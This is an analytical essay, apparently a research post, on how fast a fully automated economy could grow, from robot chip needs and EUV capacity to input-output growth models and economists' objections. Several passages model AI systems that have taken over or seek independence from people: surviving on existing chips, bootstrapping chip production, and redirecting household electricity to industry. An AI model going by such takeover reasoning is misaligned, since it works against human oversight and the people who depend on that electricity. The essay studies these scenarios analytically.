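For 100 million robots at 1 PFLOP/s, this gives 3.3 million servers with 27 million chips, which would use 40 gigawatts of electricity.

To compare this with current production, it helps to count EUV machines. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin systems take about two million EUV exposures, or 3.5 machines, according to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. At its top speed of 230 wafers an hour, a single machine could do two million exposures in a year. So the estimate seems to mean 3.5 machines working for a year at a more realistic pace. Here is what 100 million robots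 would need at the middle and both ends of Carlsmith's range:

| Computing per robot (PFLOP/s) | AI chips | Electricity (gigawatts) | EUV machines needed to print the chips in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 270,000 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 27 million | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 2.7 billion | 4,000 | 14,000 |

In the middle case, the 65 machines that ASML plans to make in 2026 could print the chips in a little over two years, if they did nothing else. At the low end, one large data centre would be enough. At the high end, the same 65 machines would need over 200 years, and the robots' computers would use more electricity than the world now generates.

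Two errors in these numbers partly cancel out. Rubin chips do much more computing per watt than the servers in Binder's model, so the true number of EUV machines should be lower. But programs rarely reach a chip's top speed, which raises it. Binder also thinks software specialised for one task could need much less computing than a brain.

Making the AI chips for ten million humanoids a year, the top of Epoch AI's plausible range for 2030, would take only about 14 EUV machines in the middle case. In that case, robot makers would run short of reducers long before AI chips. But if each robot needed 100 PFLOP/s, the chips would take 1,400 machines, twice as many as Patel expects to exist in 2030, according to 2ooks' notes on his interview, *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*. Robots would also have to share the chip supply with the AI systems that design products, run companies and do research.

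### Lead times, money and older chips

Readers of Binder's model disagreed with him about whether chips would limit an automated economy's growth. One had long assumed that doubling the production of advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be difficult. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment in a fast-growing economy. In his model, the cost of computing barely slows growth. He argued that if chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can start building more of them sooner. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the statistics he used might hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector.

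The reader wasn't convinced that money could make up for long lead times in such a complicated industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first. After four doublings, the economy would be 16 times larger. If ASML's output grew 30% a year, it would take more than ten years to grow 16-fold, whereas an economy that doubled every year would take four.

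The evidence so far supports the reader's view. Chipmakers have plenty of money and are asking for machines as far ahead as 2030, yet ASML still can't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. This is weaker evidence about an economy in which robots do the work, because it could put a much larger share of its labour into making mirrors and lasers, and its producers would have no reason to worry about the next slump.

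Another commenter asked whether the argument was about the most advanced chips or about chips in general. The commenter thought it might be hard to expand EUV lithography quickly, but quite possible to make many more chips of older types. Chipmakers name each generation by a nominal size, such as 7 or 3 nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. They can make 7-nanometre chips with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by building up each fine pattern from several coarser ones. According to Tom's Hardware, this takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used DUV machines to produce a 7-nanometre phone processor, though it may not get enough working chips from each wafer to make them cheaply in large numbers.

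TSMC also made Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, without EUV. On eight-bit arithmetic, the A100 is about a third as fast as the chips in Binder's servers. A workforce of 100 million robots would therefore need about 85 million A100s instead of 27 million newer chips, and more electricity. AI systems could accept that if they had no competitors with better chips. The simple chips that control motors and read sensors, which every robot needs in large numbers, are made with even older methods.

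Older chips can be made without EUV machines, the hardest machines in the supply chain to build, but they still require other precise machines. ASML also makes most DUV machines, including about 130 a year of the most advanced type, though it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. A DUV fab still needs pure silicon, masks, chemicals and people who know what to do when something goes wrong. AI systems could learn to make these older chips sooner than the most advanced ones, then use them while working on EUV.

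### Living off existing chips

AI systems that couldn't make chips yet would have to live off the ones they had. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, which is a rule of thumb. Measured failure rates give a much wider range. If a fraction *f* of the working machines fails in each period and nobody repairs them, the time until only one in *k* still works is

time = ln *k* / −ln(1 − *f*)

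A surplus of chips would last for years. If AI systems could get by on a tenth of the chips they had at the start, they would have enough for 24 years at the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's study. At IBM's rate of 2–5% a month, they would have enough for between four and nine and a half years, or longer if capable robots could repair some of the failed chips. The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, and nobody has run AI chips long enough to know whether that would hold for 24 years. Chips stored switched off until needed would probably last longer than chips in use.

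A large robot workforce would have much less time. If 100 million robots relied on 27 million chips, about 2.4 million chips would need replacing each year at Meta's rate, and between 6 and 16 million at IBM's if robots could repair none of the failures. Without new chips, the number of robots that could work at once would start to fall in the first year, unless better software let each robot use less computing.

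## How fast a fully automated economy could double

Shortages of gearboxes, lithography machines and trained engineers limit how fast industry can grow from its current state. Suppose AI systems had overcome these shortages, so that robots did every job in the mines, power stations, factories and fabs, and no kind of machine was scarce relative to the others. By most published estimates, this industry would take between six months and two years to double using today's production methods, whereas today's economy takes decades.

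### Two quick estimates

Forethought's research note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts with existing factories. In 2022, American manufacturers used physical capital worth $5.4 trillion to add $2.6 trillion of value (their sales minus the materials and services they bought). The note gives both figures in billions, but this must be a slip, because by Binder's count all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion.

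Dividing the capital by the yearly output gives 2.1 years, which Forethought takes as a naive doubling time. Strictly speaking, it is a payback time. The factories would need 2.1 years to make goods worth as much as themselves if none of the new goods helped with the work. If new machines start making more machines immediately, the growth rate is

*g* = 2.6 / 5.4 ≈ 0.48 a year

and the capital doubles in 0.69 / 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. Wear makes this longer again. If 8% of the buildings and machines wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.40 a year and doubling would take 1.7 years.

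Forethought makes several rough adjustments to its two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the estimate ignores labour, which is about half the cost of making capital goods. But robots would cost less than workers, and a factory without people can run day and night. Forethought thinks these savings outweigh the labour costs. It also guesses that very capable AI systems could run the same factories two to four times as productively, which brings the doubling time to about a year or less. Without that last guess, the estimate would stay near two years.

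The second estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes a robot could do six times as much work, because it works around the clock (a factor of three) and an AI system directs it as well as the most productive workers direct themselves (a factor of two). Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

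Forethought considers a five-month doubling time too fast. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, since the owner can spread the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would have to recover that cost in one year, so this part of the price would be ten times as high. A five-month doubling would also require new factories to be built within weeks. Forethought thinks both problems become much smaller at a doubling time of around two years. It then reduces its estimate to about a year or less again, because cheap AI engineers and managers might halve the cost of a robot.

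It rightly puts less weight on this second method. A robot can earn a worker's wage only if it has a machine or a building site to work at. The factor of six also describes robots that don't exist. At the speeds Epoch AI reports, a current robot produces 25% to 83% of a worker's daily output. That is worth $10,000 to $33,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would take three to ten years to pay for itself.

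Forethought's main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". In the appendix, Forethought also notes that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Those industries could draw workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy is doubling.

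### The Von Neumann growth rate

Both estimates treat all capital as interchangeable, but much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, can't be used to build a factory. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the power stations that supply manufacturers with electricity, and those would have to double too.

John von Neumann, whose self-copying machine works in theory, also found a way to calculate how fast an economy can grow when every industry needs the products of others. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand with given production methods if it reinvests everything it makes.

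Take an economy with two products, machines and electricity. To make one new machine a year, it needs 1 installed machine and 0.2 units of electricity a year. To make one unit of electricity a year, it needs 3 installed machines. Suppose it has 160 machines, and 100 of them build new ones. They make 100 machines a year and use 20 units of electricity, which keeps the other 60 machines busy. So 160 machines produce 100 more each year, or 0.625 for each machine. In general,

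*g* = 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 3) = 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625 a year

The economy doubles in 0.69 / 0.625 ≈ 1.1 years. Without the need for power stations, it would double in eight months, because each machine in the machine factory makes one more a year. If a unit of electricity needed 6 machines instead of 3, growth would drop to 1 / (1 + 1.2) ≈ 0.45 a year and doubling would take 1.5 years. More than half of all machines would be generating electricity.

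Growth also depends on how the machines are divided between tasks. If the same economy used 130 machines for building and only 30 for generating electricity, it would generate 10 units, enough to make 50 machines a year, and 80 of the building machines would stand idle. The economy can therefore reach the maximum growth rate of 0.625 only after it has the right proportions of machines.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation is the same but takes a computer. For each product, total output has to cover three uses: what other industries use up, what replaces worn-out equipment, and what adds to the stock of equipment. In symbols,

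*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. Per dollar of an industry's output, the table *A* records how much of each product it uses up, *D* how much it needs to replace what wears out, and *B* how much equipment and building it must have in place. If every industry depends, directly or indirectly, on every other, only one value of *g* solves the equation with positive output in every industry. That value is the Von Neumann growth rate, and the matching *x* gives the mix of outputs needed to grow at that rate. According to the related turnpike theorem, an economy with a distant goal does best to move to this mix, grow with it for most of the time, and switch near the end to making the goods the goal requires.

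### 398 American industries

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026, revised on 9 May) solves this equation for the United States. It uses official input-output tables from 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from every other. Other government data show what equipment and buildings the industries own and how quickly these lose value, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that private companies rely on, which raises total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

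He then replaces each industry's workers with robots and computing, in proportion to its wage bill. In his model, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works day and night at a person's pace. He bases the amount of computing on Carlsmith's middle estimate for the human brain.

If plants ran only as many hours as they do now, this economy would grow at 0.56 a year and double in 1.2 years. The Census Bureau asks factories how much they could produce in a national emergency, with round-the-clock shifts and realistic stops for maintenance. At that level, the economy would grow at 0.79 a year and double in about ten and a half months. Binder expects robot factories to do somewhat better, since robots could change tools and make repairs faster than human crews. But harder use might wear machines out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency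 growth rate would fall by about 0.025.

These rates are far above the few percent a year at which rich economies grow now, mostly because rich economies put little of their output into expanding production. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder points out that building far more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. An economy that can manufacture its workers could staff the new factories.

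The economy would also be very different, with most of the effort going into ordinary heavy industry. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals such as steel from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output, and the data centres running the AI 0.5%.

However, that is true only while robots and computing are cheap. If both cost ten times as much, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year at emergency levels, and from 0.56 to 0.33 at current levels, where the economy would take 2.1 years to double. Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold cost increase would not significantly affect growth, but his own table shows a drop of about 40%.

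The expensive case is also closer to the robots of 2026. Binder assumes that each robot does the work of four people. If each did 25–83% of one person's work instead, the same output would require 5 to 16 times as many robots. His central figure therefore depends on robots that can do every job and work as fast as people.

### Waiting for buildings

New capital produces nothing while it is under construction. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the cost of a factory. In an economy that doubles every ten months, steel and machinery that sit on a building site for two years could instead have helped to multiply output several times over.

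*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, a sequel by Binder, explains the effect with an economy that makes only one product. Suppose each unit of capital makes *a* new units a year, which start to work after a delay of *L* years. The units that start work today were made *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*). So

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With no delay, *g* equals *a*. Treating the machines-and-electricity economy as a single product gives *a* = 0.625, for a doubling time of 1.1 years. A six-month delay lowers growth to 0.49 a year, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.33, for a doubling time of 2.1 years. Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. If *a* doubled to 1.25, growth would double too in an economy without delays, but with a two-year delay it would rise only from 0.33 to 0.48. Pushing growth far above one doubling a year would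 therefore require building faster as well as making more productive machines.

In the full model, Binder gives buildings one delay and everything else another. At emergency levels, yearly growth comes out as follows:

| Delay for equipment | No delay for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

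The average delay is shorter than the construction time because builders add materials throughout construction. If they add them evenly over six months, the average piece is in place for three months before the factory is finished. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most of them in three to six months, which would make the average delay two to three months or less.

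He may be too optimistic about that, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A chip fab that takes two years to build and another year to reach full production has an average delay of about two years. If every building in the economy had the same delay, and equipment took an extra six months, the economy would still double in a year and a half.

In the sequel, Binder gave each industry its own delay, with extra time for those such as chipmaking that take long to start up, and got nearly the same result, 0.68 a year. This assumes that AI systems face no permits or paperwork and match the fastest construction yet demonstrated. Some delays would remain, because concrete has to set and a new fab's process has to be refined until its chips work. The calculation also leaves out waiting lists. Customers now wait years for some transformers and turbines, mostly because other orders are ahead of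 theirs. An industry with the right proportions would have enough transformer factories to avoid a queue, but one that was only starting to grow would still face it.

### Who uses the output

So far, all output has gone back into production. Some of it would go to people, if people were still in charge. Economists often model this choice with a formula that weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

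growth = (*g* − *ρ*) / *η*

The rate *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that a disaster wipes out their investment. The number *η* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and most estimates put it between 1 and 2. In Binder's illustration, which is consistent with an *η* of 1.5 and a *ρ* of 10% a year, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years.

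Binder expects competition to push the owners of automated industry to reinvest more than this. Take two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the industry of the second after two years.

The table shows how each step changes annual growth, with the doubling time in brackets. Every row includes the steps above it. The delays are one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

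| Step | Current hours | Emergency hours | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| Robots and computing instead of workers | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.6) |
| Costlier ores and energy | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
| Delays | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

The fourth row is more relevant than the fifth for AI systems that had taken over, because they would not have to house or feed anyone. They might still spend much of their output on weapons or on computing that didn't contribute to growth, and this would slow them down just as human consumption would.

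A fully automated economy could keep growing without more consumer demand, because its output would be mostly steel, machinery and power stations. These are always useful to anyone who wants more industrial power, such as two states in an arms race or an AI system trying to become independent of people. The common objection that an economy can grow only as fast as people want more goods is reasonable for an economy that serves human customers.

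### What averages can hide

The method has worked fairly well on a smaller question. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output tables, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. That projection covered one product over five years, whereas four or five doublings would multiply the whole economy by 16 or 32 and give it proportions that no economy has ever had.

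Data from other countries partly support the US estimate. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were faulty, growth rates range from 0.39 a year for Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 for France (doubling in 1.0 years). The US rate is 0.54 with these tables and 0.61 with the detailed ones. Binder concludes that coarse tables understate growth because they average fast-growing industries with slow ones.

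Still, 398 industries are coarse compared with a real supply chain. The tables have no separate line for EUV mirrors or precision reducers. The capital data are coarser, covering only about 70 broad industries. Each of the 398 gets the average of its broad industry, so a chip fab counts as needing only as much equipment per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry. This probably understates what fabs need.

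One badly measured input would slow growth surprisingly little if its only problem is that it takes a long time to make. Suppose an economy would grow at 0.60 a year, but 1% of its capital turns out to take three years to make. The economy has to start making those items three years ahead, in the quantities a much larger economy will need. It therefore needs about 5.6 times as many in use or under construction as it would without the wait. But 5.6% is still a small share, so growth falls only to 0.57.

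An input could limit how fast the whole economy doubles if its supply can't grow any faster, however much labour and equipment goes into it. If ASML's growth of roughly 30% a year were a ceiling, and every industry needed a fixed share of new chips, no industry could keep doubling faster than every 2.6 years. The tables record what companies bought in 2017, not how quickly anyone could have made more, so they don't show whether an input's growth is capped or just slow. ASML's growth rate is partly a commercial choice, so it probably isn't a hard ceiling, but nobody has worked out what the ceiling is.

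### Fixed recipes

The calculation also assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 mix of materials and equipment for each unit of output. Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* that this is too cautious. Companies chose that mix when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so they bought durable machines that save labour. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would do nearly all of its work after the economy had become thousands or millions of times larger, when the machine would hardly matter. A cheaper machine that lasted five years would be a better use of the steel.

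Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes a separate delay for each industry, and looks for savings that need no new technology. Removing things needed only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems, raises the rate to 0.88. He is most confident about this step. Adding better management, shorter-lived equipment and a shift back to labour-intensive methods raises it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

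Binder also found that the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers have replaced workers with equipment for decades, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital per tonne of steel. With cheap robots, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder let a computer choose the cheapest recipe from five years for each of 97 products, and the growth rate went as high as 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

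These gains are much less certain than the original estimate. Binder warns that his figures for switching from machines to labour extrapolate from small wage changes to a fall of more than 90%. Products are also difficult to compare across 70 years, because a machine tool made in 1947 differs from one made in 2017.

The recipes could also be wrong in the other direction, making growth look too fast. The tables include workers only as wages, which leaves out that a worker also notices an odd noise, bends a bracket that doesn't fit and remembers which valve sticks. Robots that couldn't do this would need more sensors, more precisely made parts and more spare machines than the 2017 plant had, and this extra capital would lower the growth rate. Binder's cost for replacing a worker covers a robot and its computer, but no changes to the plant around them.

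### Earlier models with similar answers

Binder says his result is in line with earlier estimates, including a well-known one by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001), growth jumps from 4.3% a year to 45% when machines become cheap enough to replace human labour, and the economy then doubles every 18 months. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because fast growth has different causes in the two models.

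In Hanson's model, output depends on labour, computers and other capital, with diminishing returns when all of them grow together. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35% a year at a continuous rate, and that general technology improves by 1% a year. Once computers can do all the work, labour and computers together have a weight of 0.27 in production, and other capital has a weight of 0.5. Steady growth is then

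(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45 a year

Nearly all of this comes from the falling price of computers. If their price stayed constant, the second term would vanish and growth would be 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4% a year, no faster than before. Binder holds technology fixed and still gets a doubling in about a year, because in his model twice as many machines can always make twice as much. Hanson's model is very sensitive to its weights, and raising them all by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. Hanson also ignores wear and assumes new capital is ready at once, both of which make growth look faster.

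So the important disagreement is about diminishing returns. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in 2025, review models of both kinds. In the simplest, machines can do everything that people do, and the growth rate of capital is

*g* = *sA* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines, *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year, and *A* is "how many machines a machine can build per year". This is Binder's model with one industry. If *A* is 0.7, *d* is 0.1 and owners reinvest everything, growth is 0.6 a year. If they reinvest half, it is 0.25. When *A* itself improves, growth keeps accelerating.

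The result changes if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which this fixed factor receives 5% of income. Each additional machine then helps a little less, and growth eventually settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. With technological progress of 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow 20% a year, doubling every three and a half years. Without technological progress, growth would eventually stop. They don't expect such limits to hold growth back soon, since natural resources receive less than 5% of income today and the share isn't noticeably rising. Binder's assumption is therefore probably a fair approximation for the first few doublings.

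### Possible and likely

These calculations are all based on the assumption that robots will be able to do all the work, so they aren't evidence for it. Binder acknowledges this. He argues that economists who forecast only a few percentage points of extra growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he grants that they may be right. But he thinks they should then defend that prediction as a claim about technology, because he sees nothing in the economics of production that rules out rapid growth.

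That challenge is fair, and it also limits what his own work can establish. In a preface to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) remarks that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. All of their numbers could be correct even if full automation is a century away.

Trammell and Korinek report that recent data on the supply chains of robots and computers show little sign yet of machines driving their own growth. They add that one would expect little warning if such growth began with AI systems automating research.

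## The first years of the transition and the tasks that still need people

Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, the economy could not start doubling every year, because it makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. To reach the mix of industries that allows the fastest steady growth, the American machinery industry would have to double about four times relative to everything else, and basic metals would have to expand nearly as much. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder estimates that during this transition the first doubling of energy production would take four to five years, and the second about half as long.

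### A sector that grows from nothing

Binder starts with a simple model. Investors build a separate set of automated factories, whose capital is worth *K*. These factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital grows at the steady rate *g*. The ordinary economy, with a yearly output of *Y*, also gives them a fraction *f* of that output. Each year, *K* therefore increases by

*gK* + *fY*

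If the sector starts from nothing, then after *t* years it has

*K* = (*fY* / *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes *k* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when *K* equals *kY*, and the time it takes is

*T* = ln(1 + *kg*/*f*) / *g*

Physical investment, such as buildings and equipment, is about 13% of American GDP, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for *f*. At that limit, with *k* at 3 and *g* at 0.6 a year, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. It takes 12.5 years if the new sector gets only 0.1% of GDP. (Binder's own figures are about five and about twelve.) Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth therefore delays the doubling by only eight years, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output. The doubling time is more sensitive to *g*. Halving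 it lengthens the first case to 6.9 years and the second to almost 23.

The sector's own reinvestment overtakes the contribution from the rest of the economy as the main source of growth after ln 2 / *g* years, which is about 14 months here, whatever the value of *f*. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the word "breakaway" for a related point, at which the income from machines and AI labour can pay for further automation without any savings from wages. Breakaway concerns only money, so a sector could reach it and still need people to make its bearings.

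Both ends of Binder's range are a little too simple. Most of the 13% currently replaces things that have worn out, so if the new sector took all of it, the old economy would shrink. A share of 5% would mostly avoid this and still give a doubling in six years. At the other end, 0.1% of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, roughly the price of one advanced chip fab. The formula works for any starting size, but a real sector couldn't copy itself until it had at least one of every kind of factory it needed, or could buy what was missing.

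### Seventy-one industries

The fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, because using the 398 from the earlier calculation would have made the computation impractically slow. An imaginary planner decides at every moment which industries to expand and which factories to leave idle. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows, and the planner has to keep consumption and net exports at today's level.

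Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Construction takes somewhat longer. The slowest of the important industries is utilities, which is mostly electricity. It is already large, so the planner has little slack to redirect, and new power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses it as his measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. The table gives the number of years until utilities have grown by each amount:

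| Growth in utilities | Free labour | Robots at their estimated cost | Same, with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

By the third doubling, the economy is close to the right proportions and growing at nearly its steady rate.

These figures assume that new factories work as soon as someone has paid for them. Binder adds a construction lag and a limit on how much of its output the economy invests. With plants running day and night, utilities then take this many years to grow:

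| Share of output invested | Construction lag | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | Over 10 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. That would require Americans to invest far more than they do now. If they kept consuming about 80% of what they produce, the first doubling would take almost six years even without any lag. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed it up further, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

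The planner also has advantages that nobody would have in practice, since it knows exactly what every industry will need and starts with an economy in which robots can already do everything. Binder notes that investors might hesitate at first and that early automated construction would probably be slow. But the economy may have shifted a long way towards robots and machinery before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition. He doesn't quantify either effect.

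In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run day and night. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of robot production in 2030 and finds the two roughly consistent for the early years, but the comparison can't support the model's figures for later years. The amount of work these robots could do is also uncertain. Using Binder's figure of four workers per robot, 20 million robots would replace 80 million people, but at 2026 robot speeds they would replace between 5 and 17 million.

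### What scrapping the old economy would save

The United States has about $50 trillion worth of buildings and equipment, much of it in homes, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing industrial economy would need far less of. In Binder's model, demolishing some of this to reuse the materials and parts saves a few months at most, even if an unrealistically high fraction is recovered. Much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and most of the rest is producing things that people need. Giving up new cars, furniture and other durable goods for a while makes almost no difference, because they are less than 2% of consumption.

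Forethought expects existing factories to help more by switching to making robots. Tesla's conversion of its Fremont plant shows that a car factory can do this within months. But robots are a very small part of what the growing economy has to produce, and converted car factories don't supply other needs such as electricity.

AI systems that had taken over wouldn't have to maintain today's level of consumption, so they could redirect household electricity, more than a third of the American total, to industry. Binder didn't model this case. Redirecting the electricity would probably shorten the first doubling, but it would be dangerous for AI systems that still needed the people in those homes.

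### AI systems that direct human workers

During the transition, industry might need more human workers than before. Binder expects a boom in which investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. The prices of physical goods would rise, underused factories would get busier, and more people might work in them until there were enough robots.

Forethought treats this as the first of three stages of an industrial explosion. AI systems can already do the thinking at this stage, but people still do most of the physical work. Workers carry phones or other sensors, an AI system watches what they do and gives each one advice as they work, and it uses the recordings to redesign whole factories. This needs no new robots, so it could begin early. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output by multiplying three numbers:

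2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

Forethought rounds this to about 10 and thinks it could happen within a few years.

The first number comes from differences between workers. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and within a single firm the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Advice can close only the part of this gap that comes from know-how. Some of the gap comes from strength, practice or living in an expensive city, and assembly-line workers have to work at the speed of the line.

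The factor of three comes from comparing the top firms with the average firm. Top firms often have newer machines, better locations or products that sell at higher prices, which an AI manager can't give to every firm. They may also hire the best workers, in which case the calculation counts the same advantage twice.

The last factor assumes that office workers whose jobs have disappeared take up manual work. This could well double the number of manual workers in a rich country. But they would need tools, vehicles and machines, which the economy is short of in Binder's model.

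The gain is the product of the three numbers, so modest uncertainty about each makes the gain much more uncertain. Factors of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3 would give a gain of 2.7. None of the evidence comes from a trial in which an AI system directed workers.

Equipment is a more basic limit. Binder's growth rates imply that existing American plants could make roughly 1.4 times as much with emergency shifts, and a little over twice as much if they never stopped. Making ten times as much would therefore require machines that work several times faster or many new ones. In the 71-industry model, producing eight times as much electricity takes nearly five years, even with no construction lag. Better management could help a lot in jobs where people are the bottleneck, such as repairs and building work, but a tenfold gain across all physical production within a few years looks too high.

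### One task in twenty

Full automation is also unlikely to arrive all at once. Suppose robots and AI systems can do 19 of every 20 tasks, and people still have to do the last one. The result depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another.

In the strictest case, every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. Workers start out spread evenly over the tasks. When machines take over 19 of them, all the workers can move to the twentieth, which then has 20 times as many people as before. If machines expand the other 19 tasks by the same amount, output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years. Binder uses this argument to play down the problem of tasks that resist automation, and adds that somebody will probably have automated the last ones by then.

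In general, if people still do a fraction *h* of the tasks, the ceiling is 1/*h*. It is higher if tasks can partly replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above, a plentiful task can make up for a scarce one without limit. For values below 1, a standard production formula gives

ceiling = (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

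if all the workers move to the remaining tasks, and

ceiling = (1/*h*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

if they all stay where they are. Here is the ceiling when people still do one task in 20 and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No growth | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
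| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times | 3.2 million times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The extreme values mean only that something else would stop growth first. The first row matters most for physical production, where it is often hard to substitute one input for another. For example, extra steel can't replace a missing bearing. The whole gain in that row depends on workers being able to move.

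### Why economists expect less

Many economists use the same mathematics and reach much less dramatic forecasts. In 2018 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the older idea of Baumol's cost disease to AI. When some tasks become very cheap, spending shifts to the ones that haven't, so the tasks that improve slowly come to determine how fast the economy grows. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links". They fitted a model of this kind to American data and found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

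Their forecasts are cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows for, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by then.

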